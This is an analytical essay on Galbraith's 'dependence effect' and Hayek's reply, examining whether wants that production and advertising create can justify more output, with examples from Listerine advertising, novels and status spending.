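# Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply: may producers create the wants they satisfy?

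## What economists assumed about wants in 1958

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "dependence effect" for the way people's wants come to depend on the production that satisfies them. He argued that people's desire for goods cannot justify producing more of them if making and selling the goods causes that desire. The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in a short article, *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'*, in the *Southern Economic Journal* of April 1961. He granted that people learn nearly all their wants from others, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant.

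Galbraith was a Canadian with a Berkeley doctorate in agricultural economics. He helped run American price controls during the Second World War, sat on the editorial board of *Fortune* and became a professor at Harvard in 1949, according to David Henderson's Econlib entry. He was later President Kennedy's ambassador to India. According to Benny Carlson, Galbraith wrote about forty books, which sold more than seven million copies in his lifetime. Hayek came from Vienna. He was for a time a "mild socialist", in his own words, and earned two doctorates at the university there, according to a Dallas Fed profile (1999). By 1961 he had long been one of the best-known opponents of economic planning, and in 1974 he received the Nobel Prize in economics.

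Galbraith and Hayek both wrote for readers who knew what economists usually assumed about wants. Most of those assumptions go back to an old puzzle about prices.

### Water, diamonds and bread

Adam Smith observed that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys scarcely anything, while a diamond has scarcely any use but buys a great deal. If prices reflected usefulness, water would cost more than diamonds. Smith distinguished "value in use" from "value in exchange", but this distinction did not explain why the two differ. Economists still use an explanation from the later nineteenth century, which Galbraith credits to Carl Menger, William Stanley Jevons and John Bates Clark.

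Their idea was that a buyer weighs the usefulness of a little more water, given the water he already has, rather than the usefulness of water in general. Economists call the satisfaction a person gets from a good its utility, and the extra satisfaction from one more unit its marginal utility. If $U(q)$ is the satisfaction from $q$ units, marginal utility is the slope $U'(q)$, and the principle of diminishing marginal utility is that $U'(q)$ falls as $q$ rises. Suppose a household uses ten buckets of water a day, the first to keep its members alive and the last to wash the floor. The buckets are interchangeable, so the household will pay no more for any one of them than washing the floor is worth to it. Water is cheap because most people have plenty, even though having none would be terrible. Few people have many diamonds, so the next one still brings a good deal of satisfaction, and they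 will pay a high price for it.

Galbraith noticed that this doctrine seemed to have an awkward implication, that a rich country has less reason than a poor one to care how much it produces. In the England of David Ricardo, the early nineteenth-century economist, many people were short of bread, and more of it relieved hunger and might lengthen lives. Americans in the 1950s had so much bread that its marginal utility was low, and they had gone on to spend their money on other things. Since they bought those things only after bread, Galbraith presumed that the other things were not very urgent either. It would follow that "the importance of marginal increments of all production is low and declining".

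This is a bigger step than the solution to Smith's puzzle required. That solution concerns one person's stock of one good at one moment, while Galbraith's conclusion concerns everything a country produces over generations. To reach it, he needs a way to compare different goods and different times, and economists had reasons for rejecting both comparisons.

### How economists kept output important

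Galbraith describes that refusal in his tenth chapter. On his account, economists needed diminishing marginal utility to explain prices, so they could not give it up. Instead, they stopped it from applying to economic growth.

Economists in 1958 declined to rank wants. They followed Alfred Marshall, the Cambridge economist, who held that an economist studies states of mind through their outward effects and should provisionally treat two desires as equal if they give equal incentives to act. If a man would pay the same for a pair of boots as for an evening at the opera, the economist records two equal wants without judging either. Marshall called this only a "starting-point", but Galbraith complains that later economists went no further. He says the quickest way for a student to seem badly trained was to suggest that wanting food is more legitimate than wanting a costlier car.

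Economists also argued that variety could keep wants urgent. A second loaf of bread may be worth less than the first, but that doesn't show that a first radio is worth less too. A consumer who keeps adding new kinds of goods may, "like a museum", accumulate them without any loss of urgency. Galbraith replied that people presumably acquire the more important things first. That presumption is reasonable if the available goods and their prices are fixed, but much weaker if new goods keep appearing. Some of what a rich society produces late comes late only because no one had invented it earlier, as with antibiotics, which nobody in Ricardo's England could have bought.

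More careful theorists refused to compare one person's satisfactions at different times. Galbraith imagines a poor man who has just acquired a decent diet and a roof that doesn't leak. Years later, when he is prosperous, he buys cable television and eccentric loafers (the examples are from the 1998 edition). Economists infer satisfactions from choices, and he never had to choose between the roof when he was poor and the loafers when he was rich. They therefore would not say that the roof did more for him, though common sense suggests it did. Galbraith mocks such an economist by writing in his voice, "Things have changed; he is a different man". He thought the position repugnant to common sense, but conceded in the next chapter that nobody could prove it wrong.

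Economists took wants as given. They began their analysis once a want existed, and either left its origin to psychologists or ignored the question.

Galbraith boils all this down to two propositions on which the theory of consumer demand rests, neither of them quite explicit:

1. The urgency of wants does not diminish appreciably as people satisfy more of them, or at any rate nobody can demonstrate that it does.
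2. Wants originate in the personality of the consumer, or in any case the economist may treat them as given data.

Together, these assumptions let economists keep the downward-sloping demand curve, which describes behaviour at a given moment, and still hold that growing output satisfies wants as urgent as ever.

Galbraith was a satirist as well as an economist, so his account needs checking. Frank Ackerman, in *Foundations of Economic Theories of Consumption*, describes the standard theory similarly. In this theory, consumers come to market with well-defined and insatiable desires that social life and other people's purchases do not affect. Their tastes are "exogenous", meaning that something outside economics determines them.

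Economists agreed less about the first proposition than Galbraith suggested. Arthur Cecil Pigou, then an emeritus professor at Cambridge, maintained in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that economists could compare satisfactions, within one life and between people, even though they could not measure them. He imagined two undergraduates of identical temperament making the same Continental tour, one staying in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels, each used to his circumstances. He saw no reason to think the richer one enjoys it more. He concluded that once incomes pass "a certain moderate level", further increases may well make no significant difference to economic welfare in the long run, because people get used to what they have. Galbraith reached a similar conclusion, but he reasoned that people satisfy their lesser wants last.

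Pigou was more cautious about the second proposition. He considered how having more of a thing can strengthen or weaken the desire for it, and he saw that a stronger desire does not necessarily make a person better off. A man on a fixed ration who grows hungrier gets more satisfaction from the food he has but suffers more from the lack of the rest, and may end up worse off. But when desires change spontaneously, Pigou wrote, we can say nothing about the effect on welfare until we know the exact nature of the change, and he excluded such changes from his analysis.

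### Consumer sovereignty

Taking wants as given is a rule of method. A related principle in political economy, consumer sovereignty, held that consumers' preferences should decide what is produced and how outcomes are judged. William Harold Hutt, an economist at the University of Cape Town, put the term into print in 1936, but Desmarais-Tremblay shows in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* that the idea was older. Smith had called consumption "the sole end and purpose of all production", and the American economist Frank Fetter had written in 1905 that the market is a democracy "where every penny gives a right of vote". In such a democracy the rich have more votes, a point Galbraith makes in passing when he notes that the price of mink reflects the demand of an opulent minority.

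The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* distinguishes a descriptive and a normative use of the phrase. The descriptive claim is that markets respond to what consumers want. The normative claim is that they ought to, and that this is the test of how well an economy performs. Someone who rejects the descriptive claim because he thinks firms shape what consumers want may still accept the normative one.

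Most economists came to defend consumer sovereignty on the ground that people are better off when they get what they want. According to Persky's *Retrospectives* (1993), however, Hutt paid only passing attention to consumer welfare or market efficiency and cared mainly about who should hold power in a free society. Desmarais-Tremblay records that Hutt thought other people mould our desires, sometimes deliberately, and that he doubted the social usefulness of "persuasive advertisement". Galbraith's argument threatens the welfare defence, but a defence based on liberty can hold even if wants come from outside. To refute Hutt, Galbraith would also have to show that people whose wants others have shaped no longer exercise a power of their own.

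Hayek knew this second defence firsthand. When he arrived in London as a visiting professor in 1931, Lionel Robbins, the head of the economics department at the London School of Economics, sent Hutt to greet him and bring him to dinner.

### Keynes and Duesenberry

Two economists had already questioned the usual assumptions in ways that Galbraith could use. One was John Maynard Keynes, who divided human needs into two classes in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). We feel absolute needs whatever the situation of other people, and relative needs only if satisfying them "lifts us above" our fellows. Keynes thought relative needs might well be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". Absolute needs could be satisfied, in the sense that people would at some point prefer to devote their further energies to non-economic ends.

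From this he forecast that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, and that the economic problem might be solved, or nearly so, if there were no important wars and no important growth of population. He was writing during a slump, amid mass unemployment, and Galbraith remarks that Keynes "made no headway" on this subject because circumstances did not support him.

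Many wants fit neither of Keynes's classes. A person can want a piano because he has heard one played. That want depends on other people, but it need not involve any wish to outdo the neighbours. Hayek wrote in his reply that if needs people feel only because they know the goods exist do not count as absolute, then Keynes had described two extreme types and passed over most of the goods on which civilised life depends.

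James Duesenberry of Harvard came closer to describing a mechanism. His *Income, Saving and the Theory of Consumer Behavior* (1949) opens by rejecting two assumptions of demand theory, which differ somewhat from Galbraith's two. The first was that each person's consumption is independent of everyone else's. The second was that consumption is reversible in time, so that a family whose income falls back to an earlier level returns to its earlier habits.

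Duesenberry was trying to explain some figures on saving, as McCormick (2018) relates in *James Duesenberry as a practitioner of behavioral economics*. Household surveys showed that richer families save a larger share of their income. Yet between 1869 and 1929, while Americans as a whole grew much richer, the share of income they saved showed no upward trend. If higher income were enough to make a family save a larger share, the national share should have risen too.

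Duesenberry answered that families respond to their position relative to others. In the simplest version, a family's satisfaction depends on the ratio $c/\bar{c}$, where $c$ is its own consumption and $\bar{c}$ is the consumption it sees around it. If everyone's consumption doubles, the ratio and the pressure to spend stay the same. At any one time, however, poor families often see goods better than their own and rich families seldom do, so the rich find it easier to save. Duesenberry called this pull of other people's goods the demonstration effect. He attributed it to a society that treats a higher standard of living as one of its main goals and teaches its members to base their self-esteem on reaching it. In the passage Galbraith quotes, the desire for superior goods then "takes on a life of its own" and may drive spending more strongly than the needs the spending is supposed to meet.

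If that is right, a general rise in output raises wants along with the means of satisfying them, even without advertising. Galbraith accepted this conclusion but did not go as far as Duesenberry, whom he saw as reducing goods to symbols of prestige.

The saving figures alone could not establish Duesenberry's theory. In 1957, a year before Galbraith's book, Milton Friedman published a rival theory in which people spend according to the income they expect over a lifetime and save windfalls. Other people's consumption plays no part in it. Friedman's theory replaced Duesenberry's in the textbooks, though McCormick thinks Duesenberry's was better. In 1958, the idea that neighbours' purchases create wants was a serious hypothesis with some supporting evidence and a strong rival.

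### Public services and coercion

Galbraith attacked the theory of demand because he thought Americans were underfunding their public services, partly out of a mistaken respect for private production. People buy food, clothing and television sets individually from private firms, but a community must provide clean streets, police and epidemic control for everyone or do without, and must pay for them together. Galbraith thought it quite possible that such services grow more urgent as a country gets richer. Yet advertisers constantly praised private goods, while taxpayers regarded public ones as a burden. The book's most quoted passage describes a family driving an air-conditioned car through badly paved, littered cities to a picnic beside a polluted stream.

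The theory of wants matters here because the taxes that fund public services reduce private consumption. People sacrifice a lot for a better school if the goods they give up would have satisfied urgent wants, but they may sacrifice almost nothing if those goods would have satisfied wants that somebody first had to create.

Part of Galbraith's programme does not depend on his argument about wants. Nobody can buy a clean street for himself alone, which is a reason to pay for it collectively even if every private want is as urgent as its owner believes. The argument about wants adds half an answer to the question of how much to spend collectively. Showing that private goods are worth little at the margin does not show that public goods are worth more, because people learn to want good schools and handsome parks too.

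Hayek read Galbraith's book as an argument for "the use of coercion to make people employ their income" on purposes Galbraith approved of. He placed it in a long line of socialist writing. Socialists had promised more goods for a hundred years, he wrote, and now that socialism had failed to deliver them, people were being told to adopt it because more goods do not matter. He was not surprised that the intellectuals of the British Labour Party had taken up Galbraith's thesis so warmly. He found it more curious that American readers did not recognise it as a socialist argument.

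## Galbraith's argument, step by step

Galbraith begins Chapter 11 of *The Affluent Society*, "The Dependence Effect", by conceding that nobody can prove a rich man's wants are less urgent than a poor man's. He admits that envy of a neighbour's new car may hurt a rich man as much as hunger hurt him when he was poor. Such comparisons rest on "doubtful grounds", he wrote in *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect* (1958), an abridged reprint of the original text. By the 1998 edition he had changed the phrase to "technically vulnerable ground".

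He then says that the economists' case has a flaw anyway, and turns to where wants come from. In the next five sentences he makes two different arguments without separating them, and he adds two more before the chapter ends. The origin argument is that a want matters less if it did not originate with the person who has it. The circularity argument is that satisfying a want cannot justify the process that produced the want. The evidential argument is that the success of advertising is a sign that the wants it arouses are weak. Finally, Galbraith claims that without advertising and salesmanship the last portion of national output would be worth nothing. These arguments have different premises and would prove different things, so refuting one may not refute the others.

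### How production creates wants

All four arguments assume that production really does give rise to wants. Galbraith describes two ways in which this happens.

Passive want creation works by example. A family buys a car, and the family next door sees it and wants one too, without anyone trying to persuade them. "One man's consumption becomes his neighbor's wish," Galbraith writes, drawing on Keynes and Duesenberry. A note in the 1998 edition cites a statistical study by the economists Hendrik Houthakker and Lester Taylor, who found that for most products past consumption explained purchases better than price or income did. Galbraith reads this as further evidence that consumption increases the desire for more. It may be, but people with stable tastes would also tend to keep buying what they bought before.

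Advertisers and salesmen create wants actively. Galbraith says that their "central function is to create desires", and that making demand for a product is as important to a modern firm's strategy as making the product. An essay on the history of advertising in The New York Review of Books describes the case of Gerard Lambert, who had inherited a company that made a surgical antiseptic, later a treatment for throat infections. He didn't much care how people used it so long as they bought a lot. In the early 1920s he and two copywriters began to promote the product, Listerine, as a mouthwash for a condition they called "halitosis". One of their advertisements described a beautiful and talented girl who was often a bridesmaid but never a bride, because of her breath. This was want creation in the full sense, since few of the people who then bought mouthwash would have wanted it without the campaign.

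Galbraith concedes in a note that firms advertise largely to win customers from one another, and that creating wants is usually a by-product of that competition.

To show how large the active channel is, Galbraith cites American firms' spending on advertising. In the 1958 text he puts it at about $10 billion for 1956 and says it had been growing by more than $1 billion a year for some years. In the 1998 edition he puts it at about $110 billion for 1987, growing by an estimated $6 billion a year. In both texts he warns that not all of the money goes into creating wants.

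Nearly all of the elevenfold increase in advertising spending reflects growth in the money value of the economy, so it doesn't show a great expansion of want creation. *ad spending*, a table on the website Galbi Think!, puts advertising at 2.3 per cent of gross domestic product in both 1956 and 1987. The table also casts some doubt on Galbraith's earlier growth figure, since it shows no annual rise of more than a billion dollars up to 1956, though he may have used different estimates. The data come from a series that the advertising agency McCann-Erickson compiled. Silk and Berndt (2020), in *Aggregate Advertising Expenditure in the U.S. Economy*, describe that series as the industry's authoritative source for more than five decades, but point out that the agency typically worked from list prices and so missed the discounts advertisers negotiated.

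These figures roughly fit Galbraith's claim that a "broad empirical relationship" exists between what firms spend on producing consumer goods and what they spend on arousing the desire for them, since such a relationship would keep advertising's share of the economy fairly steady. They fit less well with his claim that, as a society grows richer, wants are "increasingly" created by the process that satisfies them. If advertising's share of the economy measures this, the figures show no such increase. The share was 3.0 per cent in 1922, when Americans were much poorer than in 1956, and according to the later monograph version of *Aggregate Advertising Expenditure in the U.S. Economy* it fell between 2000 and 2018.

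Spending is admittedly a crude measure. A dollar of television time may persuade more people than a dollar of newspaper space did. The passive channel might well grow as people see more of one another's possessions, but it costs nothing and so doesn't appear in spending figures.

### The origin argument

The first thing Galbraith says against the economists is that urgent wants must be "original with himself", meaning with the individual who has them. Set out in steps, the argument is:

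1. A want is urgent only if it is original with the person who has it.
2. Many wants in a rich society are not original, because other people contrived them.
3. Therefore those wants are not urgent, and neither is the production that satisfies them.

The whole argument depends on its opening premise, which Galbraith does not defend in the chapter. He only restates it, saying that a person's wants "cannot be urgent if they must be contrived" for that person.

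It is also unclear which wants the premise excludes. If it excludes only wants that somebody deliberately contrived, then it does not exclude a man's desire for a car because his neighbour has one, since the neighbour wasn't trying to create that desire, and the argument does not apply to the passive channel. If it excludes every want a person gets from outside himself, it covers the passive channel but also the desire for music, books and most of what people learn to enjoy. Hayek attacked this second reading.

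A British reviewer objected to this step as soon as the book appeared. His review, *Land of Plenty* (Partisan Review, 1958), was friendly on the whole, and he agreed that extra production mattered less in America than it once had. But he thought Galbraith had badly overstated his case by arguing that because advertisers contrive some wants, those wants "cannot be at all urgent". He called this "a dangerous argument".

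Galbraith then says that, "above all", wants must not be contrived by the process of production that satisfies them. This is a new argument, which would hold even if originality did not matter. The words "above all" obscure this, because they make it sound as though he were describing the worst kind of unoriginal want.

### The circularity argument

The new reason is that production cannot take credit for satisfying wants if it also caused them. In steps:

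1. Economists defend higher production on the ground that it satisfies wants.
2. Satisfying a want does not count in favour of a process if that same process caused the want.
3. Production causes many of the wants it satisfies.
4. Therefore satisfying those wants does not count in favour of production.

The conclusion is about how to defend production and leaves open how urgent the wants are. That makes the argument useful to Galbraith, who has just conceded that he cannot prove a rich man's wants are less urgent than a poor man's. The circularity argument can persuade an economist who insists that they are equally urgent, because it doesn't compare them.

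The *Partisan Review* writer thought Galbraith's argument was unnecessary because most people would agree that extra production in affluent America was much less urgent than it had been a century earlier, whether the wants it met were spontaneous or created. They probably would, but economists had taught their students not to make this judgement, and Galbraith had said he would fight the conventional view "on its own terrain".

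Galbraith's circularity argument depends little on his origin argument, as he shows in a sentence his critics could have made more of. He says consumer wants can have "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins", and one can still make an admirable case for a society that tries to satisfy them. The case fails only if the process of satisfying wants creates them.

This cannot be squared with the origin argument by supposing that the bizarre and immoral wants all spring from inside the person, though a taste for cruelty might be as original as hunger. Galbraith himself imagines a man whom demons assail every morning, filling him with a passion sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. He says there would be "every reason to applaud" an effort to find the man these goods. Yet the demons instilled these passions, and it is hard to think of a want less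 original with the person who has it. If the origin argument were sound, the man's passions would not be urgent and there would be no reason to applaud.

Galbraith then changes the story so that the man has cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them stir them to greater efforts. He might now wonder whether the answer is "more goods or fewer demons". The wants are as strange as before and, if anything, more his own doing. The only change is that his attempts to satisfy them keep them going. The story therefore supports the circularity argument, and its first half is a counterexample to the origin argument.

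Galbraith uses the squirrel wheel to make the same point. Someone who urges more production to satisfy wants that production creates is like an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel the squirrel is turning. The image also suggests that the running gets the squirrel nowhere, but the circularity argument doesn't establish that production does no good. It removes one reason for thinking that production does good, and there might be others.

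Galbraith compares the economist to a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds. Years ago somebody persuaded the humanitarian that the town was badly short of beds, and he refuses to see that a local doctor keeps them full by "deftly knocking over pedestrians with his car". Like the economist, he means well but never asks why the need persists. The example also counts against the origin argument, because a pedestrian with a broken leg needs a bed as urgently as any other patient, even though the need did not originate with him.

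The circularity argument therefore gives no reason to leave created wants unsatisfied once people have them. The injured pedestrian should get his bed, and somebody should stop the doctor. A government that cut the production of consumer goods but let advertisers carry on would be like a town that closed hospital beds while the doctor kept knocking down pedestrians. Galbraith objects to the whole cycle of creating and satisfying wants, so the fitting remedy is to create fewer of them.

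But the hospital image makes his argument look stronger than it is. A broken leg harms the patient, and the hospital can at best return him to where he was before the doctor hit him. Acquiring a want is sometimes like that, as it may have been for the women whom Lambert's copywriters taught to worry about their breath. But someone who comes to love opera and then hears a good deal of it may end up better off than if he had never wanted it. Treating all created wants like broken legs assumes that a new want is a loss and that satisfying it only makes up for the loss.

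### Ten wants

A simple example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a person has ten wants and can satisfy six of them. Output then rises enough to satisfy three more, but the increase also gives him three new wants. He now has thirteen wants, nine of them satisfied, so four remain unsatisfied, as before.

Whether he is better off depends on what determines his welfare. If it is the number of unmet wants, he is no better off, because he still has four, and he is running in the squirrel wheel. If it is the number of satisfied wants, he is much better off, having gone from six to nine. If it is the proportion satisfied, he is somewhat better off, having gone from 60 per cent to about 69 per cent.

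In general, suppose a person has $N$ wants, of which $M$ are met, and new production meets $m$ more while creating $k$ new ones. The number of unmet wants changes by $k-m$, so it stays the same if production creates as many wants as it meets. The number of satisfied wants rises by $m$, whatever $k$ is. The proportion satisfied rises if $m/k$ is greater than $M/N$. To hold the proportion at 60 per cent in this example, the three new goods would have to create five new wants.

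Galbraith does not say which of these measures he is using, but he writes as though he were counting unmet wants. He says that "Production only fills a void that it has itself created," and filling such a void only puts a person back where they started. This is a defensible view of welfare, and many ascetics have held something like it, but it oddly implies that a person with no wants is doing as well as anyone can. Counting satisfied wants is awkward too, since a firm could then improve people's lives indefinitely by creating new wants and satisfying them. Any simple count also treats a want for bread as equal to a want for mouthwash, which Galbraith would have rejected.

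The example also doesn't specify which three wants the new goods satisfy. They might be the three new ones or three of the four the person already had.

| | Before | After, if the new goods meet the new wants | After, if the new goods meet old wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wants | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Satisfied | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Unmet | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Proportion satisfied | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Satisfied out of the original ten | 6 | 6 | 9 |

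Active want creation usually fits the middle column. A firm launches a mouthwash and persuades people to want mouthwash, leaving their existing wants unchanged. The circularity argument applies directly because the same production creates and satisfies the new want.

The right-hand column shows one possible case of passive want creation. The person gets three things he already wanted, and through them, or through his neighbours' purchases, he comes to want three more. Judged by his original tastes, he has gained a great deal, even though he feels no closer to being satisfied. Galbraith describes this case when he writes that the more wants people satisfy, "the more new ones are born". The process isn't circular, because the wants that production satisfied were not the ones it created.

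Galbraith could answer that the person's old wants were once new, and that production created those too. That may be true of many of them, but production did not create the earliest wants, such as those for bread and a dry roof.

### The evidential argument

Near the end of the chapter Galbraith tells the reader not to overlook the obvious. The fact that advertisers can synthesise wants, he says, "shows that they are not very urgent". A hungry man does not need anyone to tell him that he wants food, and he is immune to "Messrs. Batten, Barton, Durstine & Osborn", a well-known advertising agency. Such people can influence only those who are so far from physical want that they "do not already know what they want". In steps:

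1. People who have an urgent want already know about it, and advertising does not affect it.
2. Advertising does create or shape many of the wants of people in rich societies.
3. Therefore those wants are not urgent.

The evidential argument, like the origin argument, concludes that created wants are not urgent. But where the origin argument holds that a want is unimportant because someone contrived it, the evidential argument treats the contrivance as only a symptom. Advertising succeeds because people don't much care. That makes the evidential argument more plausible, and it gives economists a claim they could in principle check.

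It still fails as a general rule, because advertising can also influence people whose wants are urgent. A hungry man may not know which shop is open, for example, and a baker's advertisement can send him to one bakery rather than another. We can infer from the baker's success that the man has no strong preference between bakeries, but not how much he wants bread. Galbraith comes close to this point in his note on competitive advertising, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that firms can manipulate desire on a large scale only where people do not feel the need strongly.

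People may also fail to feel an urgent need because they don't know they have it. The *Partisan Review* writer gave the example of immunisation against typhoid and diphtheria, for which, he said, spontaneous demand was so weak that governments had to run publicity campaigns. By Galbraith's reasoning, the need for a campaign would show that immunisation is not urgent. But Galbraith uses "urgent" to cover both how strongly a person feels a want and how much it matters that he gets what he needs. A successful campaign is at most evidence of how strongly people felt the want before it began.

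The Listerine advertisements show a further difficulty. Their readers had no prior desire for mouthwash, but many strongly wanted to marry, or at least to avoid disgusting their friends. The copywriters linked mouthwash to those desires by telling people that their breath was the obstacle. The want for mouthwash was new, and it may have become quite intense. In cases like this, the advertiser succeeds by appealing to something people already care about a great deal.

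Galbraith's images also fit badly with the evidential argument, which requires created wants to be weak. The man with the demons has a "passion" for silk shirts, and the goods quench a "flame". Wants that strong are compatible with the circularity argument. The two arguments can be true of different goods, but Galbraith never says which.

Galbraith's argument still supports a useful rule of thumb. If a firm has to spend heavily every year to keep people interested in a product they already understand, and they lose interest as soon as the spending stops, they probably never wanted it very much. Galbraith asks whether people can want a new breakfast cereal or detergent very much if someone must spend so much to make them want it, which is a fair question about those products.

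### Is the last unit of output worth nothing?

Galbraith states his general conclusion in two very different versions. In the more careful one, he says that economists can no longer assume people are better off when they produce more. Their welfare "may be the same", because the extra production brings extra wants to satisfy.

A page or so later he goes much further:

1. A substantial part of output meets a demand that would not exist if producers had not contrived it.
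2. Without the contrivance, that part of output would have no utility.
3. We may regard that part as the marginal part, meaning the last to be added.
4. Therefore the marginal utility of present output, "ex advertising and salesmanship", is zero.

"Ex" here means "without". Write $U(q;a)$ for the satisfaction people get from output $q$ when the amount of advertising is $a$. Galbraith claims that $\partial U/\partial q = 0$ at today's output if $a$ is zero. An economist who sees people paying for the latest goods and concludes that they get satisfaction from them is making a claim about $\partial U/\partial q$ at today's level of advertising. Both claims can be true, so observing what people buy cannot refute Galbraith's.

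This answers the common reply, made by the economist Murray Rothbard in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, that people would stop working if their wants were really satiated. Their willingness to work does show that they still value what their wages buy. But they choose to work in a society full of advertisements, and Galbraith's claim is about what they would value in a society without any. Rothbard's better objection is that Galbraith gives no standard for telling when a country has passed from poverty to affluence. Without one, it is hard to say at what income the marginal utility of output is supposed to reach zero, or why it should reach zero rather than just become small.

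The step from particular goods to output as a whole is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose that without advertising nobody would want mouthwash, so it would be worthless. The workers and materials that now go into mouthwash could then make something else, such as better shoes or larger flats. The marginal utility of all output would be zero only if people could think of nothing more that they wanted once the advertisements stopped.

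Galbraith's account of passive want creation makes this unlikely. If advertising disappeared, people would still see their neighbours' kitchens. By his own reasoning, they would go on wanting what they saw, and the goods that satisfied those wants would have some utility to them.

The value of extra output also depends on who receives it. In a note to a later chapter of the 1998 edition, Galbraith says that bringing everyone up to a high minimum income would create a large new demand for goods, and that he might have stressed this more in earlier editions. In 1958 the *Partisan Review* writer argued that if America gave its extra output away, it would consist of wheat for India, steel for Indonesia and machinery for Ghana instead of longer tail fins on longer cars, and the case for maximum production would be as strong as it had been a century earlier. So Galbraith's claim that extra output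 has zero marginal utility could hold only for goods that go to people who already have plenty.

Galbraith adds one more condition when he says that the marginal utility of output is zero *if* we regard the contrived goods as marginal. But the goods people would give up first in hard times need not be the ones advertisers taught them to want. A family whose income falls might cancel a holiday that nobody had to sell them and keep buying mouthwash.

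None of this refutes the careful version. "It may be the same" is only a claim about what economists are entitled to assume, and the ten-wants example supports it because, on one reasonable measure of welfare, the person gains nothing from three more goods. On the other measures he does gain, which "may" allows for. Whether welfare is the same or only *may* be the same matters for the public spending that Galbraith wanted. If the marginal utility of private goods were zero, and the advertising that sells them stopped, a tax that removed some of those goods would leave people no worse off. If welfare only may be the same, somebody has to find out how much worse off the tax would leave them, which will depend partly on whether the advertising continues.

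## Whether a want matters less because it was learned

Hayek called the first part of Galbraith's argument "perfectly true", because people would not desire the amenities of civilisation if they did not live among others who provide them. He thought the innate wants were probably only food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. He objected to Galbraith's next step, which treats it as obvious that a created want cannot be urgent. Hayek could see no reason to believe this. To call a desire unimportant because it is not innate, he wrote, is "to say that the whole cultural achievement of man is not important".

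Economists had discussed created wants long before 1958. Frank Knight (1922), in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, quoted J. M. Clark on businesses in which "one department furnishes the desires which the other departments are to satisfy". Knight went further than Hayek on innate wants. He wrote that people want the food their own group eats rather than nourishment as such, and that men of one group will starve or freeze before they adopt another's diet and dress. If he was right, people learn even which foods to want, and a standard that admitted only unlearned wants would leave almost nothing for an economy to produce.

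### Jane Austen and the poetry teacher

Hayek's counterexample is literature, which nobody could have wanted before it existed. He says his own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow is not "original with myself", and he finds it absurd to conclude that it matters less than the need for education. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to do it. Hayek asks whether this is wrong, and whether a pupil's taste for poetry is worth nothing because a teacher instilled it.

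Hayek treats the cases of Austen and the teacher together, but they answer different versions of the origin argument. Austen is a counterexample to the version that dismisses every want that comes from outside the person. She died in 1817 and could not have meant to shape Hayek's tastes, so a defender of Galbraith could narrow the argument to wants that someone deliberately contrived. The teacher is a counterexample to that version, because she sets out to give her pupils a want they did not have, and most people think she does them good. Galbraith might still insist that "above all" the producer must not contrive the want. But suppose the teacher is a working poet who would be glad to sell the class her next book. The pupils' taste for poetry would be no worse for that, so this third version fails too.

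A want's origin can still be a reason for suspicion. A mouthwash seller gains when people want mouthwash, whether or not the want benefits them, so a buyer has reason to question what the seller says about her breath. In such cases, the origin is evidence about whether the want is worth having, but other evidence can outweigh it.

Hayek also parodies Galbraith's claim about marginal utility by asking whether the teacher's efforts prove that a poem's "utility or urgency, ex contrivance, is zero". In that literal sense its utility may be zero, since pupils might get nothing from the poem without the lessons. But that doesn't settle what the poem is worth to pupils who had them.

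The evidential argument does not help Galbraith much here either. Years of lessons suggest the pupils did not much want poetry at first, but one of them may still reread the same poet every winter as an adult.

### Going hungry for appearances

Hayek distinguishes between wants for status and wants that people learn from one another. He complains that it is fashionable to treat all influence of other people's example as keeping up with the Joneses, when much of it is learning from their experience. A want for status would disappear if nobody else could see the purchase or if everybody already had the same thing.

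He then asks what would follow if some people did spend money purely for status. He recalls Europeans who often went without enough food to dress and live respectably. Their effort may have been misguided, he says, but it did not show that they had more money than they could use wisely, or that the food they gave up was unimportant.

Hayek is right, and his example damages Galbraith's case more than he noticed. Galbraith had called a hungry man immune to the advertising agencies, but the respectable Europeans in Hayek's example were hungry and still put a want they had learned from their society ahead of food. Knight had made the point more generally in 1922, writing that for practical social purposes beauty, play, convention and even "vanities" are more necessary than food and shelter. Such choices show that a learned want can be as strong as an innate one, though they do not prove that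 respectability matters more than food.

But Hayek was too quick to say that status-seeking is not really relevant to Galbraith's thesis. It is irrelevant to the origin argument, but it is the best example for the circularity argument. Suppose the clerks in an office all buy better suits to look more prosperous than one another. Each has paid for a suit but has the same standing as before, because the purchases have raised the standard each was trying to beat. By contrast, one reader's enjoyment of Trollope takes nothing from another's. So it matters how much of a rich country's spending goes on status, and Hayek offers only his impression that people usually exaggerate it.

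### A country without novels

Hayek thought the example of literature refuted the circularity argument as well. He asked rhetorically whether the production of literature "cannot be defended as satisfying a want" because production alone provokes the demand.

Suppose nobody in a country has ever read a novel. People entertain themselves with songs and gossip, and they don't miss novels because they have never heard of them. A printer then publishes a hundred novels, and within ten years half the adults buy several a year and would be upset to lose them. Was it good that the printer began publishing them?

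There was no demand for novels until the printer began, so he cannot defend his business by saying that he was meeting one. A tobacco company that arrived in the same year could offer the same defence and cite similar sales, and its customers might want cigarettes even more than his want novels. If satisfying demand were enough, it would justify both businesses. Most people who approve of only the printer must have some other reason.

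Many reasons might justify the printer's work besides the fact that it satisfies the want for novels. Novels relieve the boredom of winter evenings, and people wanted relief from boredom before the printer came. Readers may learn how other people think, and may later be glad that they took up the habit. Hayek suggested another reason in *The Constitution of Liberty*, in a passage that Murray Rothbard quotes in *Professor Galbraith and the Sin of Affluence*. He argued that what the rich spend on luxuries pays for experiments with new things, and that only a society that has already advanced some way can see "the next range of desires and possibilities". On this view, production is partly a way of finding out what is worth wanting.

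The circularity continues even after people have come to want novels. Closing the press would then frustrate them, which is a real reason to keep it open, just as there was a real reason to give Galbraith's injured pedestrian a hospital bed. But that reason does not last forever, because the children born each year do not yet want novels, and the printer creates the want in each new generation by continuing to print novels.

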